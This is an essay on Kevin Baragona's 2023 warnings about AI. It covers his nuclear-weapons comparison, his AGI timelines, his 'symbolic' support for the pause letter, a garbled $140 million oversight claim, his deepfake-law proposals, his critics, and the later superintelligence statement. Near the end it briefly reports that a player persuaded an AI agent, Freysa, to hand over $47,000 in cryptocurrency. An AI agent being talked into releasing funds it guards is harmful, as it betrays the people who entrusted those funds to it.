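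Finally, the world has seen nuclear destruction, and Hatz notes that there is no agreement on the risks of AI like the one that followed Hiroshima. The years before the bomb may be the better parallel. Several of the studies she reviews look at the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Baragona's remark would have been more accurate had he compared AI to nuclear physics in 1939. But even then, physicists could calculate how much energy a splitting atom releases, and there is no similar calculation for the danger from superintelligence.

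Hatz thinks the analogy is worth keeping. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from nuclear policies that failed, and take ambitious proposals more seriously because statesmen once considered similar ones. These uses don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. That is a good defence of the research, but it does little to support Baragona's claim that the two are alike.

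### How soon

Baragona guessed in 2023 that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, or between about 2028 and 2033. The Daily Mail's article on him gave a much later date, 2045, for when machines were predicted to surpass human intelligence.

Baragona's range looks closer to what people expected three years later. In February 2026, Zweibelson thought AGI, by which he meant AI far beyond human ability, would arrive within a decade or sooner. His article opens with a fictional scenario in which OpenAI announces a preliminary version in late 2026, more than a year before the earliest date in Baragona's range.

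## What he wanted done, and how he was received

Baragona's remedies were milder than his comparison to nuclear weapons might suggest. He signed the pause letter but didn't expect the AI labs to stop, and he had no hope of an agreement that included China. He did recommend a law aimed at deepfakes, which are fake videos or recordings of real people.

### A symbolic pause

Baragona told The Sun that the letter was meant "to give humanity a break to act", then called it "a symbolic act to get people thinking". He also called it symbolic in an iTnews interview. He was a bit more enthusiastic with BrainBox, calling a pause "a really good first step", though he said that "no one really knows how to stop the threat".

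Baragona's word "symbolic" could be an excuse, because he seems to have used it a couple of months after signing, when it was obvious that nobody was pausing. But many other signers had never expected a pause either.

For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signatory from MIT. The 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They spoke to 21 people and offered online forms to those who had no time to talk. They admit that the sample is very small and biased, and it probably overrepresents academics and people who like discussing AI. Baragona is not among the participants they name.

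Almost none of the participants had much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former software executive, doubted that anyone who signed had much hope of one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Others wanted regulators to act faster or, like Baragona, wanted the public to pay attention.

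His fear of catastrophe was less typical. A large majority of participants did not foresee the apocalypse described in parts of the letter, and many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Baragona shared some of those worries, but he also called himself a doomer.

Camilo Rojas of the MIT Media Lab, one of the participants, thought it was dangerous to present a chatbot as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. His complaint applied to Baragona's own company, DeepAI, whose chatbots included a motivational coach.

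### The $140 million claim

Baragona believed the letter had worked as a symbol. He told iTnews that it had "had an impact", and cited the congressional hearings on AI as evidence. He also suggested it had helped bring about a $140 million AI oversight department under Vice President Kamala Harris.

The White House announced no such department. Baragona seems to have merged two items from its 4 May fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). One was $140 million from the National Science Foundation for seven new AI research institutes. The other was a meeting that day between Harris, senior officials and the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

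The institutes don't oversee anyone. According to NSF, their subjects include defence against cyberattacks, farming and forestry, disaster management, and screening children for speech and language problems. The institute closest to Baragona's description is led by the University of Maryland and studies whether people can trust AI and which policies would help.

The letter can't have prompted the funding either. NSF had already planned seven awards and $140 million in its October 2021 call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*. Full proposals were due by 13 May 2022, ten months before the letter, and NSF had announced one of the seven institutes by January 2023.

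The letter may still have influenced the meeting with Harris, though the fact sheet doesn't mention it and lists several steps that the administration had taken earlier. The hearings are a better example of its influence. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who organised the letter, also pointed to them and to the British government's plan for an AI safety summit in an interview with The Guardian (2023) that September. But Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own letter, and ChatGPT would probably have brought technology executives before the Senate eventually even without it.

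### Punishing specific harms

In the iTnews interview, Baragona recommended "strictly enforcing against specific harms" instead of regulating AI as such. For example, he wanted the law to treat using a deepfake to trick people into thinking a politician has said something as "a major crime". Otherwise, he said, governments should let the technology develop "as freely as possible" so that society could benefit.

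This is strange advice from someone who had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Governments control uranium and nuclear facilities, rather than letting people develop weapons freely and prosecuting whoever sets one off, because punishment after an explosion comes too late. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, made a similar point about AI to Struckman and Kupiec. He said software developers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI there may be a future "where you only have one shot".

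Punishment also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A larger disaster would raise the expected damage without raising that limit. The threat of prison would add some deterrence, but not if the disaster is human extinction.

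None of this is a problem for a law against deepfakes. The damage from one fake video is limited, and a court can still punish the person who made it.

Some other signers suggested the kind of policy that Baragona's comparison implies. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous participant raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though with varying certainty. Vardi was mostly worried about the present, and also said, "Doomsday is not upon us." So Baragona, a self-described doomer, recommended milder measures than Vardi did.

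The most charitable reading is that he wanted labs to pause work on the most powerful systems, which might lead to superintelligence, while companies such as DeepAI carried on making picture generators. The pause letter made a similar distinction, and Baragona supported the pause in the same interview. This reading would also fit his remark to the Daily Mail, in which he compared only superintelligence to a nuclear weapon. But he told iTnews that "the technology" should develop freely, without saying which technology he meant, and he complained to The Sun that there was "zero regulation".

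Resignation seems a more likely explanation. Baragona told iTnews that the United States lacked "the right set of leaders" to regulate AI, and that politicians of both parties seemed unable to work together on anything so complex. If he had given up on a pause, on China and on Congress, a law against deepfakes may have been the most he could hope for. That is a reasonable way to choose a deepfake policy, but it offers no remedy for the danger from superintelligence.

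(The advice also suited DeepAI. Rules for AI developers could have cost the company money, whereas a law against deceptive deepfakes would mostly affect the people who make them. There is no evidence that this was his motive.)

He doesn't seem to have worked out his position in much detail. He said in the same interview that deepfakes should not exist, and he told The Sun that nobody should deploy the technology behind them. That would mean banning a type of AI, which goes further than punishing people who misuse it.

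### "My only livelihood"

The newspapers made Baragona sound more important than he was. The Daily Mail and The Sun both presented their interviews with him as exclusives. The Daily Mail called him a "tech mogul", though his company had perhaps ten employees, and The Sun called him an "insider" and a "veteran".

Fox News treated him as a general expert on AI in its article about stalking, although DeepAI was known for generating images, not for finding faces. He complained in the interview that the AI industry "is not having its 'come to Jesus' moment".

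Creative Bloq and The Sun both quote him asking, "What are we building here? Why do we need this stuff?" In Creative Bloq he is talking about AI in general, but in The Sun the words follow a complaint about deepfakes. He may have repeated himself, or The Sun may have borrowed the quotation, in which case its article is unreliable evidence of what he was talking about.

Interviewers were surprised that someone who sold AI wanted to stop it. Creative Bloq's reporter wrote that the founder of an AI company was "the last person we might expect to raise concerns", and asked whether signing the letter was a little contradictory. Baragona answered that DeepAI was his "only livelihood".

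That explains why he didn't close the company, but it is a weak defence, since people in many harmful trades could say the same. A better defence is that DeepAI was doing little or nothing to bring superintelligence closer, so closing it would hardly have reduced the danger he feared most.

Others in AI have faced the same charge. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Dario Amodei of Anthropic "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it. Whether or not LeCun was right about Amodei, the contradiction is much greater for a company that trains some of the world's most powerful models than for one that sells image generators.

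Baragona was more open to a charge of hypocrisy on the smaller dangers. He complained to The Sun that people developed such software because "it's fun and I can do it", but he had recommended AI art to Creative Bloq as "a cool technology that's fun to play with". Hypocrisy would not make his warning wrong, though. The warning even deserves a little extra credence because it went against his business interests, though less than it otherwise would, since the interviews also gave DeepAI free publicity.

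### Distraction and hype

Nobody seems to have answered Baragona by name. The Daily Mail printed a statement by Scott Opitz, the chief technology officer of the automation company ABBYY, but it was about the pause. Opitz said that pausing AI development was like putting toothpaste back in the tube, because AI was already everywhere. But the letter didn't ask anyone to withdraw existing AI. Opitz also called a voluntary pause implausible, which was a stronger objection.

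BrainBox contrasted Baragona with Marc Andreessen and Kyunghyun Cho, though neither was replying to him. Cho, a New York University researcher whose work on machine translation helped lead to the technology behind ChatGPT, thought talk of extinction was a distraction. He complained in VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative* that it was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of the Senate hearing and found no proposals for dealing with the harms AI was already causing, or for making the most of its benefits. Cho said that when a senator raised the military use of AI, Sam Altman could not offer a single idea for regulating it.

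Worrying about extinction doesn't have to crowd out everything else, though Cho may well be right about that hearing. The White House fact sheet, issued about five weeks after the pause letter made the news, was largely about present-day concerns such as discrimination by algorithms. Baragona spent much of his time with reporters on deepfakes, stalking and jobs. Whether extinction deserves less attention also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Cho agreed that a rogue AI could be dangerous.

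Cho's other complaint is harder for Baragona to answer. Cho said that he avoided telling people his own views on AI risk because he was only one person and his authority was "not well-calibrated". Baragona, who had far weaker credentials, told The Sun that the world in ten years "looks like science fiction — it should terrify you".

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, criticised the hype about AGI from longtermists, people who think that protecting humanity's distant future is among the most important moral tasks. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres says that longtermists promoted AGI as a "messianic thing that's going to save humanity". According to Torres, billionaires believed them, companies began trying to build AGI, and the same people then panicked about the speed of progress.

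This account may be partly true as history, but it doesn't show that the panic was mistaken. If longtermists persuaded rich people to fund a dangerous technology, that is a reason to blame them, but the technology is still dangerous. The account also doesn't fit Baragona very well. His 2023 interviews are about software, jobs and smarter machines, and he got into AI because he liked AI art.

Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist also quoted in the article, objected more directly that nobody had developed a "digital mind" or was developing one. That would count against Baragona's description of AI development as "growing a digital brain". It matters less to the question of whether AI is dangerous, because the Future of Life Institute, in a passage that Struckman and Kupiec quote, attributes the risk to AI's "competence" and not to its "malevolence or consciousness".

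The commercial version of the hype objection fits Baragona better, because he sold AI, and telling a newspaper that AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons makes it sound impressive. But frightening people about superintelligence and supporting a pause would be odd ways to advertise subscriptions to a picture generator.

### After the letter

The labs did not pause. Tegmark told The Guardian that he had never expected the letter to stop them. Like Baragona, he blamed competition, saying many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were stuck in a "race to the bottom". But he considered the letter a success because it had made fear of AI socially acceptable.

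Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec in April 2023 that he thought companies had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. More than two years later, The Decoder concluded that the letter had made no difference to the industry's pace. That conclusion is much easier to believe, given how many more powerful models companies have trained since the letter.

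The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg reported that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. It has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

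The prohibition has no time limit, and it applies to superintelligence rather than to anything more powerful than a particular model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description slightly understates a text whose signers "call for a prohibition", although the prohibition would end if developers met the conditions.

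Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signers as different as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Beatrice Fihn, a former leader of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, also signed. Baragona is not among the prominent signers Hardin names, though he may still have signed.

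The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because the other 95% may include people who were undecided.

This statement fits the nuclear comparison better than anything Baragona proposed in 2023. It would prohibit the technology he likened to a weapon without affecting his picture generators, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting rivals to agree. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular online video creators, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements", the sort of remedy Baragona had dismissed.

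World leaders were at least discussing the subject by September 2026. Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in their United Nations speeches but asked for practical solutions. Two months later, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported more demands to stop the race after Meta's chief said that superintelligence "is arriving".

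Baragona's later comments seem to be mostly about business. *Kevin Baragona*, his profile on Qwoted, a service connecting journalists with sources, summarises two of them, neither about superintelligence. In one, he suggests that an open "AI operating system" could reduce companies' costs but warns of "premium prices" if a few firms control it. In the other, he discusses a $47,000 theft of cryptocurrency from an AI system and recommends extra security checks and human review of high-risk transactions. The theft was probably the November 2024 contest in which a player persuaded an AI agent named Freysa to hand over its money, so the comment would date from then or later.
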